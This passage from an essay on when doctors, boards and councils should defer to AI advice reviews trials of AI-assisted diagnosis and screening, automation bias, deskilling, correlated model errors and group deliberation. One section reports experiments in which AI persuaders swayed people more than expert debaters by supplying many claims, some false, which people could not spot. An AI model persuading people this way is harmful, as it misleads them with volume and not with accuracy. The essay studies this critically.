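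Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They draw on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of results that also included the AI working alone, the pair again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This division of labour had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but only three experiments there had fixed the division in advance.

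For the update, AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one hospital. The finding about divided labour is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Some human-AI pairs achieve complementarity, meaning they outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who worked with a language model to decide how much stock to order scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the better alternative, which scored 0.484. The comparison was demanding because the people without the language model still had recommendations from a conventional optimisation program.

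Even when a pair makes more mistakes than the system alone, the person shouldn't necessarily defer, because they may catch the system's most serious mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 patients, and four of its ten mistakes are missed fatal infections. The doctor catches all four. She also wrongly overrules the classifier on eight healthy patients and sends them for a test they don't need. The pair is right about 86 patients, four fewer than the classifier alone, but most hospitals would prefer the pair. The experiments mostly count all mistakes equally, so a hospital can't use them to find out whether it is in this position.

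### Doctors with a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 50 American doctors, run in late 2023. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

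Doctors received points for the right diagnosis, but also for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each one, and proposing sensible next steps. A model can write such lists quickly, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may leave out things she knows. The scores may therefore exaggerate how much better the model was at diagnosis. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave the model, while the doctors had to write their own.

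The trial was small, and its 95% confidence interval for the benefit of GPT-4 ran from −4 to 8 points. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Doctors have benefited more from GPT-4 in later trials. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint, tested whether a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis would improve on Goh's result. The 70 clinicians scored 75% without the model, 82% if they gave their own answer before seeing the model's, and 85% if they saw the model's first. The model alone scored 90%. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, covered treatment and other decisions after diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 again scored higher than those without it.

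So it now seems that doctors do gain something from a language model. Goh's other finding, that doctors with the model do worse than the model alone, has held up better. All these trials used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. If the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis persists, stronger models could widen the gap, because people would outperform the AI less often.

A defender of preemption could cite this gap as support, since on written cases like these the doctors would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. But the doctor and the model had the same information, which human clinicians had already chosen and summarised. Nobody had to notice that a patient was short of breath or avoided a question. Goh and colleagues warn against letting the model diagnose on its own, because the trial didn't test interviewing patients or collecting data. Their result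 is therefore relevant to a board that decides from a file, but much less relevant to a doctor who has examined the patient.

The questions in the trial on management had no clear right answers, so experts agreed on the scoring rules. A high score therefore means that a doctor's decisions resembled the experts'. The experts' preferred treatment may be wrong for a patient who, like Dr. Parker's, fears bleeding more than a clot.

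### Screening for cancer

The largest trials of AI advice test narrower tasks with real patients. Sánchez reviews the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, a sign that screening missed them earlier, were no more common in the AI group.

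AI assistance has given similar results in colonoscopy. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when a program marked suspicious spots on the screen, and in 40.4% without it. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and neither this trial nor MASAI measured whether fewer people died of cancer.

Sánchez suggests why advice seems to help more here than in the JAMA trial. When a program marks a spot on the screen, the doctor can check it at a glance, but she may have to think as much to check a language model's diagnosis as to reach her own. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it favours the instrument view, on which the doctor uses the output to look more closely and makes the judgment herself.

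These trials compared doctors who had AI with doctors who didn't. They provide good evidence for using AI advice but little evidence about how much weight to give it, because they don't show whether the doctors improved on what the AI could have found alone.

### Following advice too little

"Algorithm aversion" is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than they do, while "algorithm appreciation" is a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Milella and Cabitza, 2026) reviews experiments that found each. People may stop using an automated aid after it makes a mistake, even if they know it is more accurate than they are. People relied more on other people when predicting which jokes would be funny, but more on algorithms when answering numerical questions with objectively correct answers.

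If a doctor has seen the classifier succeed many times, one mistake should lower her estimate of its accuracy only slightly. If it was right in 90 of the last 100 cases, one more mistake lowers its accuracy from 90% to about 89% (90 out of 101). A doctor who then refuses to use it is giving one vivid case far more weight than the others.

Milella and Cabitza also surveyed 610 people in Italy between late 2022 and early 2024. They coined the word "algority" for people's tendency to grant an algorithm the authority they might otherwise give a human expert. Respondents imagined, for example, that a navigation system contradicted a friend's directions to her own house, or that they faced trial for a crime they hadn't committed and could choose whether an AI would help to judge them. People with more trust in automation were only slightly more willing to defer. The highest correlation was 0.26,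 so trust accounted for at most about 7% of the variation. Those with more respect for traditional authority were a little less willing to let an AI judge them in court.

More than 60% of the survey's respondents were under 26, and the questions were about hypothetical situations, so the results are weak evidence of what a radiologist does with a real film. But respondents' stated trust in automation revealed little about when they would defer, which gives hospitals a reason not to expect much from choosing staff by their attitude to technology.

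### Following advice too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

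Real systems make far fewer mistakes than this one did, and the readers' mistakes here could not harm patients. At the rates measured in the experiment, the least experienced readers would have rated about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion. They followed the wrong suggestions too often, but they also rejected a fifth of the right ones, which the phrase "automation bias" obscures. Even the very experienced readers would have reached only about 71%.

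This complicates using automation bias to argue against deference. Preemptionists already accept that someone who always defers will adopt all of the system's mistakes. The experiment is a better objection to the rule of nudge and to other advice to heed a system without obeying it, because the readers were free to use their own judgment in that way and many did worse than if they had obeyed.

A system can also mislead people by marking nothing. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten readers in Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and contained unusually many AI errors, but the result suggests that readers took an unmarked film as a sign that there was no cancer and gave that sign considerable weight. Lange's fourth condition,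 novel evidence, assumes that people keep looking for things the system may have overlooked, but these readers apparently looked less carefully when they had the prompts.

Training may not be enough to keep bad AI advice from impairing people's judgment. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, half received advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

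People respond to AI and human advisers in much the same way. Wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. This supports philosophers' use of theories of human testimony and disagreement to think about AI, at least for predicting how people will react. It also means that replacing the AI system with a trusted colleague wouldn't protect a doctor from following bad advice.

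### Who should answer first?

A hospital that can't make its doctors better judges of advice may still be able to change when they receive it. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements on four medical tasks. Radiologists looked for abnormalities in knee MRI scans, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, specialists and trainees watched short endoscopy videos of the bowel, and a group with relatively little expertise classified electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

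| Arrangement | MRI | X-ray | Endoscopy | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76 | 79 | 77 | 54 |
| System alone | 80 | 78 | 82 | 70 |
| Doctor sees the advice together with the case | 84 | not tested | not tested | 82 |
| Doctor answers, sees the advice, then answers again | 77 | 88 | 80 | 66 |
| Second doctor decides if the first doctor and the system disagree | 87 | 89 | 85 | 63 |

No arrangement gave the best result on every task. Calling in a second doctor did best on three tasks, though on X-rays it beat letting the first doctor answer again by only one point. On ECGs, showing the advice from the start worked best, and calling in a second doctor did worse than using the AI system alone.

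Kempt and Nagel want software that responds only after the physician has entered her own diagnosis. When doctors answered first and then reconsidered, however, they did worse than the system alone on three of the four tasks. On MRI scans, the radiologists agreed with the system 68% of the time both before and after they saw its advice. People who have committed to an answer seem reluctant to change it. *From Tool to Teammate* found no significant difference between clinicians who answered first and those who saw the model's answer first, although the second group again scored slightly higher.

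A doctor's initial answer is still valuable if someone else uses it. The arrangement with a second doctor resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. Cabitza and colleagues calculate the arrangement's expected accuracy as

*HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*,

where *H* is a doctor's chance of being right and *A* is the system's. The first term covers cases in which the first doctor and the system are both right. The other two cover disagreements in which the second doctor sides with whichever of them is right. The formula assumes that errors are independent. For doctors who are right 80% of the time and a classifier that is right 90% of the time, it gives 92.8%, nearly three points more than the classifier alone.

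The formula also explains what went wrong with the ECGs. Under the rule, two doctors who agree can outvote the system, so the rule beats the system only if two agreeing doctors are more reliable than it is. If each doctor is right 80% of the time, two who agree are right 94% of the time, and they should outvote a system that is right 90% of the time. The people who read the ECGs were right only 54% of the time. When two of them agree, they are right 58% of the time, so they shouldn't outvote a system that is right 70% of the time.

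This is the best experimental support for the rule of disagreement, but it supports a simpler version than Kempt and Nagel had in mind. They valued second opinions because colleagues exchange reasons, whereas the second doctor here exchanged none. The gain came from another independent reading, which fits Lang's suspicion that a human second opinion may often work much like a classifier.

Cabitza and colleagues only simulated the second doctor in this arrangement, by drawing another person's answer from those they had already recorded. In a hospital, the second doctor would probably know that there had been a disagreement, might hear what the system had said, and could follow its advice when it was wrong. The participants also worked on old cases in a laboratory, and only the MRI and ECG studies tested advice from the start. The arrangement would also add to radiologists' work, since about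 32 in every 100 MRI cases would have needed a second reading.

### Do explanations help?

Dorsch and Moll recommend that systems give reasons, counterfactuals and a statement of confidence. Until recently, the wider experimental evidence on such explanations was discouraging. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor stated confidence significantly affected how well human-AI pairs performed, and they advised researchers to focus less on both.

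The 2026 update is more encouraging about explanations. Generative AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. This doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations helped people judge the advice. If the AI is usually better than the person, explanations that merely persuade people to follow its advice also improve the average result.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tried to find out which form of explanation works best. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from brief descriptions and scans. One group had no help, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

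- *A bare diagnosis*, with little or no explanation. These radiologists did 5 percentage points better than the group without help, which could have been chance.
- *A list of five possible diagnoses*, in order of likelihood and with a short justification for each. The improvement was 2.5 points, which could also have been chance.
- *A step-by-step argument* for one diagnosis, which researchers call a chain of thought. The improvement was 12.2 points, too large to put down to chance.

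Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the written steps enabled radiologists to detect and correct the model's mistakes. This would support Dorsch and Moll's claim that reasons help, but two of Spitzer and colleagues' other results make the conclusion less certain.

The model was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65% for the first item on its lists. Some of the radiologists' improvement may therefore have come from better advice. The step-by-step argument had no significant effect when the analysis included only cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. Another analysis, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether the model was right, still favoured the step-by-step argument over the other two. Whether the written reasoning itself helped remains unclear, partly because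 the restricted analysis left out many of the cases in which advice made the most difference.

Second, the radiologists weren't noticeably better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis when it came with an argument. They adopted the model's mistake about 30% of the time, whether the diagnosis came with an argument or alone. Those who received a list of diagnoses adopted the model's wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time. This is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon. Perhaps a list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives. However, each radiologist saw just 20 cases, so the figures rest on only a handful of mistaken outputs.

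The experiment didn't address whether a language model's stated reasons produced its answer. Sánchez is sceptical of programs that explain a classifier's output after the fact, because their explanations are only approximations. A small change in the input can alter them, and two methods may explain the same output in contradictory ways. A doctor who accepts the more convincing of two such explanations becomes more confident, possibly without being better informed.

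The experiments give some support to Dorsch and Moll's case for designing systems that present their reasons. They give less support to the hope that seeing those reasons will help people learn when to disagree, which a doctor would need to know to do better than the classifier.

### Loss of skill

All of these studies measure how people perform while they have the advice. Critics of deference also worry that doctors who rely on a system will become worse at working without it. Until 2025 this worry was mostly speculation.

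Sánchez describes the first direct evidence, a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres had introduced a program that marks possible adenomas, but their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. In the study, 19 experienced doctors performed 795 unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the program arrived and 648 in the three months after. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth.

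The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients who had an unassisted colonoscopy after the program arrived may have differed from the earlier ones, or something else may have changed at the centres during those six months. The study also can't show whether the doctors lost a skill or just looked less carefully on days when the program was off. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other direct study of the question, so the result still needs to be replicated.

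The possible loss must also be weighed against the benefit of using such programs. In the trial with 685 patients, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas was 14 percentage points higher with the program's help than without it. This gain and the possible loss were measured in different countries and different kinds of study, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. But patients could be better off if the program is always available, even if doctors now perform worse without it. The decline would matter most when the program failed or missed something the doctor used to notice.

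The main danger for the hospital board is that relying on the classifier could make the doctors less accurate, which would then make deference look justified. Suppose the doctors are right 80% of the time when the classifier arrives, but only 70% of the time after some years of relying on it. The accuracy of the rule of disagreement would fall from 92.8% to 86.8%, below the classifier's 90%. Once each doctor's accuracy drops below 75%, two agreeing doctors are less reliable than the classifier. A manager who looked only at the current figures would conclude that the hospital should always follow the classifier, although the doctors' input could once have made its decisions more accurate.

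This is another reason to have doctors diagnose some patients before they see any advice, even if showing it from the start gives better results in the short run. Sánchez recommends that hospitals measure how clinicians perform with and without AI. The Polish centres could detect a decline only because they hadn't yet used the program for every patient.

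## When the advice enters a group: discussion, voting and shared sources

When one doctor follows a classifier's mistake, a colleague may still catch it, but this is less likely if the colleague has read the same output. A group is often more accurate than its members because they make different mistakes, and advice that reaches all of them can lead them to make similar ones.

### Reading the output before voting

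Suppose again that the hospital board's three doctors are each right in 80% of cases and the classifier in 90%, with unrelated errors. A majority of the doctors is then right 89.6% of the time. If one doctor adopts the classifier's output and the other two vote on their own judgment, the majority is right 92.8% of the time, because her vote is in effect the classifier's. If a second doctor also adopts the output, accuracy falls to 90%, because those two votes decide every case. The board can reach 94.4% if all three doctors judge for themselves and it then combines their votes with the classifier's output.

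Copying the classifier therefore doesn't make this board less accurate, but it makes agreement misleading. Three doctors who agree after judging independently are right 98.5% of the time, while three who have copied the classifier are right only 90%.

This can happen without anyone copying deliberately. Suppose the classifier returns "yes" and the first two doctors to speak say yes because they followed it. The third doctor, who thinks the answer is no, will put the probability of disease at 97% if she treats her colleagues' views as independent, and she will probably keep her doubts to herself. If she knew they had only followed the classifier, she would put it at 69% and might ask for another test.

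### Whoever presents the output

If only the chairman sees the classifier's output, the board may react differently depending on whether the chairman reports that it "found a tumour" or "flagged a shadow". A hospital can prevent this by showing everyone the output on a screen.

With a language model, the user also chooses the question. Suppose a model would advise against a rent cap for 80% of the possible phrasings of the question. A councillor who favours the cap tries five phrasings. If the answers are independent, he has a 67% chance of getting at least one that supports him. If he gets one, he can truthfully tell the council that the AI recommended a cap.

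Organisers of human discussions have similar power. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) say the main weakness of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected citizens discuss a policy, is that the organisers choose the experts, the priorities and the pace. They think an "AI Reflector", a language model that prompts people to reflect on their views and then summarises those views, could reduce this dependence on organisers. But somebody would still have to choose the model and write its instructions, and that person's influence might be harder for participants to notice than an organiser's.

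### Experiments on conformity and teamwork

People may also go along with a group to avoid standing out. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared how strongly three sources influenced people's moral decisions: a human group, an AI system that gave only its decision, and an AI system that also gave reasons. The average scores, where lower means more conformity, were 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without them. The difference between the human group and the AI with reasons could have been due to chance. Giving reasons seems to have made the AI about as influential as a group of people, whether or not the reasons were good.

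Participants gave their answers aloud and filled in individual forms. With the human group, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that didn't. People often seem to have agreed with the human group only in public. A secret ballot would therefore help members resist pressure from their colleagues, but it might do little about an AI system's influence, because that also affects what people write privately.

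Most research on AI advice concerns one person and one system. For *The need to move away from agential-AI*, Cabitza, Campagner and Simone (2021) gave six small teams of students a geography quiz. Each member answered every question alone before the team gave a joint answer. The table shows average results for the two teams in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Members per team | AI's stated accuracy | Preliminary test | Members alone in the quiz | Team answer |
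|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member at a time answers and can consult the AI or a teammate | 3 | 85% | 67% | 37% | 62.5% |
| The team sees the AI's advice, then discusses | 5 | 46% | 44% | 34% | 54% |
| The team discusses without AI | 5 | none | 41% | 48% | 73% |

The teams without AI did best, although their members had scored lowest on the preliminary test. Cabitza and his co-authors conclude that discussion mattered more than AI support, and that an AI system is more useful for prompting discussion than for advising one member.

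The experiment is too small to support much of this. The teams differed in size, skill and the accuracy of their AI, and the two teams without AI scored 88% and 58%. The claim about triggers also depends on comparing the team answers with the preliminary test, which included easier questions. If we instead compare them with the members' own answers in the quiz, the teams that could consult the accurate AI gained about 25 points and the teams that discussed the weak AI's advice gained about 20. If the accurate AI really was right 85% of the time, the teams that had it would have done much better by copying all its answers.

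### Several members, one model

If three members of a five-person council ask the same chatbot about a rent cap, they may arrive with the same opinion and form a majority. Because each can honestly say that she looked into the matter herself, the council may treat their opinions as three independent judgments when they came from one source.

Using different chatbots helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they may have a larger share of those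 mistakes in common.

More recent results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse, since it also weighted the weakest and strongest models equally. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but with 15 models answering, one will sometimes be right by luck.

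A councillor might instead ask a second chatbot to check the first one's answer. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of check by treating one model's answers as the truth and grading other models against them. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because mistakes they shared with the grading model were counted as correct. The council would learn more by checking the answer against its own housing records.

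AI models can also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three now-outdated models on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which made the three equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because everyone who thinks an event is unlikely errs in the same direction when it happens. Taken together, the site's human forecasters were still much more accurate than any of the models.

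Spiro also looked for signs that these forecasters had begun to copy language models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On 179 questions, their forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but the movement towards the truth could explain this. The test gives little reassurance about a council in 2026, because it had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size Spiro estimated. It also compared forecasts from before the release with forecasts from about three months after it, when few people can have relied on chatbots for long.

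A group could consult a panel of AI systems, but the members would then have to make sense of several answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people each received advice from such a panel. Larger panels did not steadily increase reliance on the advice, and wide disagreement among the systems confused people.

### Why persuasive advice can be wrong

A member who reads out a chatbot's argument also brings its persuasiveness into the discussion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 preprint that has since been revised, reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position before and after chatting with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which it was. The AI systems moved people 4.6 percentage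 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, and had spent about eight hours preparing.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser increased it by 7 pence.

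The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and came in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People's sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

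These results show why persuasiveness isn't evidence of accuracy. The researchers had assigned the AI a position to defend, so its success doesn't indicate that the position was right. If a chatbot would be equally persuasive for and against a rent cap, a councillor should give no weight to the fact that it persuaded her. She may still have learned something, but only from its specific claims, which she can check. She could also ask the chatbot for the best case on the other side and see whether that persuades her too.

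Hackenburg and colleagues studied private conversations between strangers, not meetings. In a council, another member can object to a claim, and people may trust a familiar colleague more than a chatbot's argument. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, but a council that votes the same evening would do so before the effect had faded.

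### A participant or an input?

Some proposals go further and give language models a role in the discussion itself, such as speaking for absent people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) tests whether models can do what a discussion is supposed to do when values conflict and there is no agreed correct answer.

On such questions, the discussion doesn't have to produce agreement. It should at least help people connect what they want with their reasons for wanting it. Political scientists measure this with the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after the discussion, participants rate statements about the topic and rank the possible policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely the ratings correlate (*r*) and how closely the rankings correlate (*k*). The group's score is

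1 − 2 × the average of |*r* − *k*| over all pairs.

If two councillors' ratings of the reasons correlate at 0.8 and their rankings of the policies at 0.7, they score 0.8. Two opponents with correlations of −0.6 and −0.5 also score 0.8, because they disagree about the policies about as much as they disagree about the reasons. But two councillors with correlations of 0.8 and −0.2 score −1, because their shared reasons don't lead them to similar policies.

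Flechtner draws on 1,980 runs with groups of five language models and 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, scoring 2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the models improved their index by an average of only 0.029, with a range of plausible values that included zero, compared with 0.099 for people. Their index rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

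The models also began with only about a third of the variety of views found in human groups. In a small follow-up reported by Flechtner, personas based on real participants' views gave the models more initial variety than people had, but the models' index did not improve.

Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with identical instructions, so similar views were to be expected, but groups that mixed models from different companies were only slightly more varied. Models that already reason alike may also have less room to improve on the index. The study gives reason to doubt that a discussion among models can replace one among citizens, but it doesn't show whether a model can help five people discuss a question, because the models talked only to one another.

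Flechtner concludes that a language model should not be an "epistemic agent" in group discussions, meaning a participant whose contributions carry independent weight in the group's reasoning. It can be a tool whose output people interpret while they decide what counts as a good reason. It might summarise documents, translate, or suggest considerations that someone has missed. Flechtner thinks people have stopped using a model as a tool once they start trying to convince it.

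That last test is too strict, because a doctor may argue with a model just to find out whether its diagnosis survives an objection. An input can also count for a lot, as a biopsy does. The board can count the classifier's output as two votes and still regard this as the doctors' own rule for weighing evidence. The distinction matters more for whom the group has to convince. The doctors have to answer a colleague who dissents, but when they depart from the classifier's output, they only have to explain why to one another.

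The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, is harder to classify. It drafts a statement that a group might agree on and revises it based on the members' reactions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner objects that a statement may be popular because it is well worded, even if nobody has engaged with an opposing view. The members' approval shows only that they accept the statement, so a group would have to measure separately whether they understood one another.

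### When the question is about values

One argument against deferring to an AI model on contested questions, even if it reasoned perfectly, is that there may be no correct answer for it to know. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a group's will depends partly on the method used to measure it. Suppose four voters rank three options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. A wins if each voter names only a favourite. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, B wins by nine points to eight. A system could predict the result under either rule, but it couldn't discover which result the voters "really" want.

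This example shows that preferences don't always determine a single collective choice. One policy could still be morally better than another, though philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. If such answers exist, a system could in principle be a superior in Elga's sense even on euthanasia, but it is hard to see how anyone could check its record.

Revel and Pénigaud's other argument applies even if the system knows best. Drawing on the philosophers David Estlund and Cristina Lafont, they warn of "a new form of epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. They argue that knowing more than others does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. Political authority must be granted by a community of equals who can also withdraw it. If people came to regard a system as superintelligent, they could hardly claim to be qualified to overrule it, and they would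 defer to it blindly. They would also lose some of their self-respect as people whose claims count. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore let AI summaries of public opinion guide a debate but not bind anyone.

A council could answer that it has authorised the system conditionally, by voting to follow its advice on housing for a year and keeping the power to stop. This would meet part of the objection. But to use that power sensibly, the councillors would have to recognise bad advice, which is difficult if they have given up judging the question themselves. They can also learn from a moral argument without running into the objection, because a councillor who adopts a conclusion because she now understands the reasons for it has not deferred.

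### Survival or quality of life

Most decisions involve both facts and values, so a defender of deference can reply that the group should delegate the factual part and keep the rest. The hospital board can test this with a patient who has throat cancer. Suppose that surgery would give him a 60% chance of being alive in five years but would remove his voice box. Radiotherapy would preserve his voice but give him a 45% chance. If he considers life without his natural voice worth a fraction *q* of life with it, surgery is better for him when

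0.60 × *q* > 0.45,

that is, when *q* is above 0.75. The system can supply the percentages and the patient can supply *q*. The doctors have no reason to vote on *q*, since none of them will have to live without a voice.

The reply works here because the system gives forecasts. If it returned only "surgery", its output would depend on a value of *q* that nobody on the board had seen. For example, developers who trained it on past treatment decisions might have built in the preferences of the doctors who made those decisions.

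Choosing what to forecast is also a value judgment. A patient who mainly hopes to live until his grandchild is born next spring needs to know his chance of surviving one year, and the better treatment over one year may not be the better one over five. Someone has to ask him what he hopes for before the system makes its forecast. They also have to ask about pain, difficulty swallowing and weeks in hospital, which may matter to him as much as his voice.

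Factual errors can also change which choice fits a patient's values. If the real chance of survival with radiotherapy is 50%, surgery is better only when *q* is above 0.83. A patient with a *q* of 0.8 would choose surgery because of the wrong forecast, although nobody had interfered with his values. The hospital can at least detect such errors by following up its patients.

He may also be unsure of *q*, because he has never lived without a voice. A system could collect former patients' reports about their lives, which are factual information. These would help him make up his mind, but he could still reasonably give a different answer from theirs.

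Separating facts from priorities is much harder for a council considering a rent cap. Its members may disagree about whether current tenants' rents matter more than the number of homes available in ten years, and the choice of forecast could favour one side before the debate begins. The system may also have no record of successful forecasts on either question. The council can still ask for separate estimates of both outcomes and debate the priorities itself, but it has less reason than the board to defer to the system on the facts.

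### Building the system into the group's shared tools

Cabitza, Campagner and Simone think that presenting an AI system as an agent with a verdict invites people either to follow it too readily or to reject it out of prejudice. They propose making it part of a "knowledge artifact", a set of computer tools that a group maintains together and uses to reason about its cases. For the hospital board, these tools might:

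- show the past cases most similar to the patient's, and the most different ones
- let the doctors change a detail of the case and see what difference it makes
- estimate how far the doctors who labelled the training films would have disagreed about a film like this one
- collect the arguments the board has already made and show which of them conflict.

The system could also give several probabilities or decline to classify a difficult film. The doctors would have to combine this information and could add what they learned to the shared record.

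The proposal is partly a response to failures in practice. Cabitza and colleagues describe a large technology company that built a program to predict which clients were about to leave. The program was more than 80% accurate, but the company's salespeople couldn't see why it had listed a client or what they should do about it, and they stopped using it.

Parent (2026) defends a similar idea for politics in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*. Parent would keep generative AI out of the decision itself, because people can't inspect how it reaches its answers and tend to find polished language authoritative. The AI could instead help citizens contribute to a public knowledge base where anyone could trace the reasons for a decision.

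With this approach, a group may lose useful evidence if it never sees the system's verdict. Similar cases might not convey as much as the classifier's "yes". The choice of cases could also steer the board, perhaps less visibly than a verdict would. Cabitza and his co-authors didn't test a knowledge artifact against ordinary advice, so their quiz doesn't show which is better. The board could use both, examining the similar cases first and seeing the classifier's probability afterwards.

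### Rules for the meeting

The simplest protection is for members to record their judgments before they see the system's output or hear one another. People are reluctant to change a recorded judgment, but this matters less on a board than for a doctor working alone, because the chairman can combine the recorded judgments with the output even if nobody changes her mind. The chairman can also keep the first judgments anonymous to make it easier for members to change their minds in discussion.

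The board can then see the output before or after its discussion. If it waits, the doctors can share what they know about the patient before a "yes" from the classifier influences what they mention. The doctor who heard about an old lung operation is more likely to bring it up while the question still seems open. Waiting takes time, though, and in an emergency the board may have to start from the output. A group whose members are much less accurate than the system also has little to gain from waiting.

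The board might also assign one doctor to contest the output. This helps when everyone else is inclined to accept it, but the others should consider only what she finds, since she would have objected to any output. She will be most useful if she has specific things to look for, such as information the classifier never received or a type of patient for which it has done badly. If a colleague suspects that the classifier is right and the doctors are wrong, someone should contest the doctors' verdict in the same way.

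A council that uses a language model throughout its work can't easily hide the output until the end. Instead, it can hold one shared session where all members see the questions and answers, and treat the result as a single source. It can also ask the model to argue both sides and limit each to a few claims that members have time to check. In the persuasion experiments, shorter and slower messages removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters, but the AI remained persuasive.

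Whatever order a group chooses, it should decide how the output will count before anyone sees it. If the hospital board agrees in advance that the classifier will settle split votes, a doctor can't treat the output as decisive when it supports her and as only a suggestion when it doesn't.

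## Who answers for the decision, and whether that should affect how far people defer

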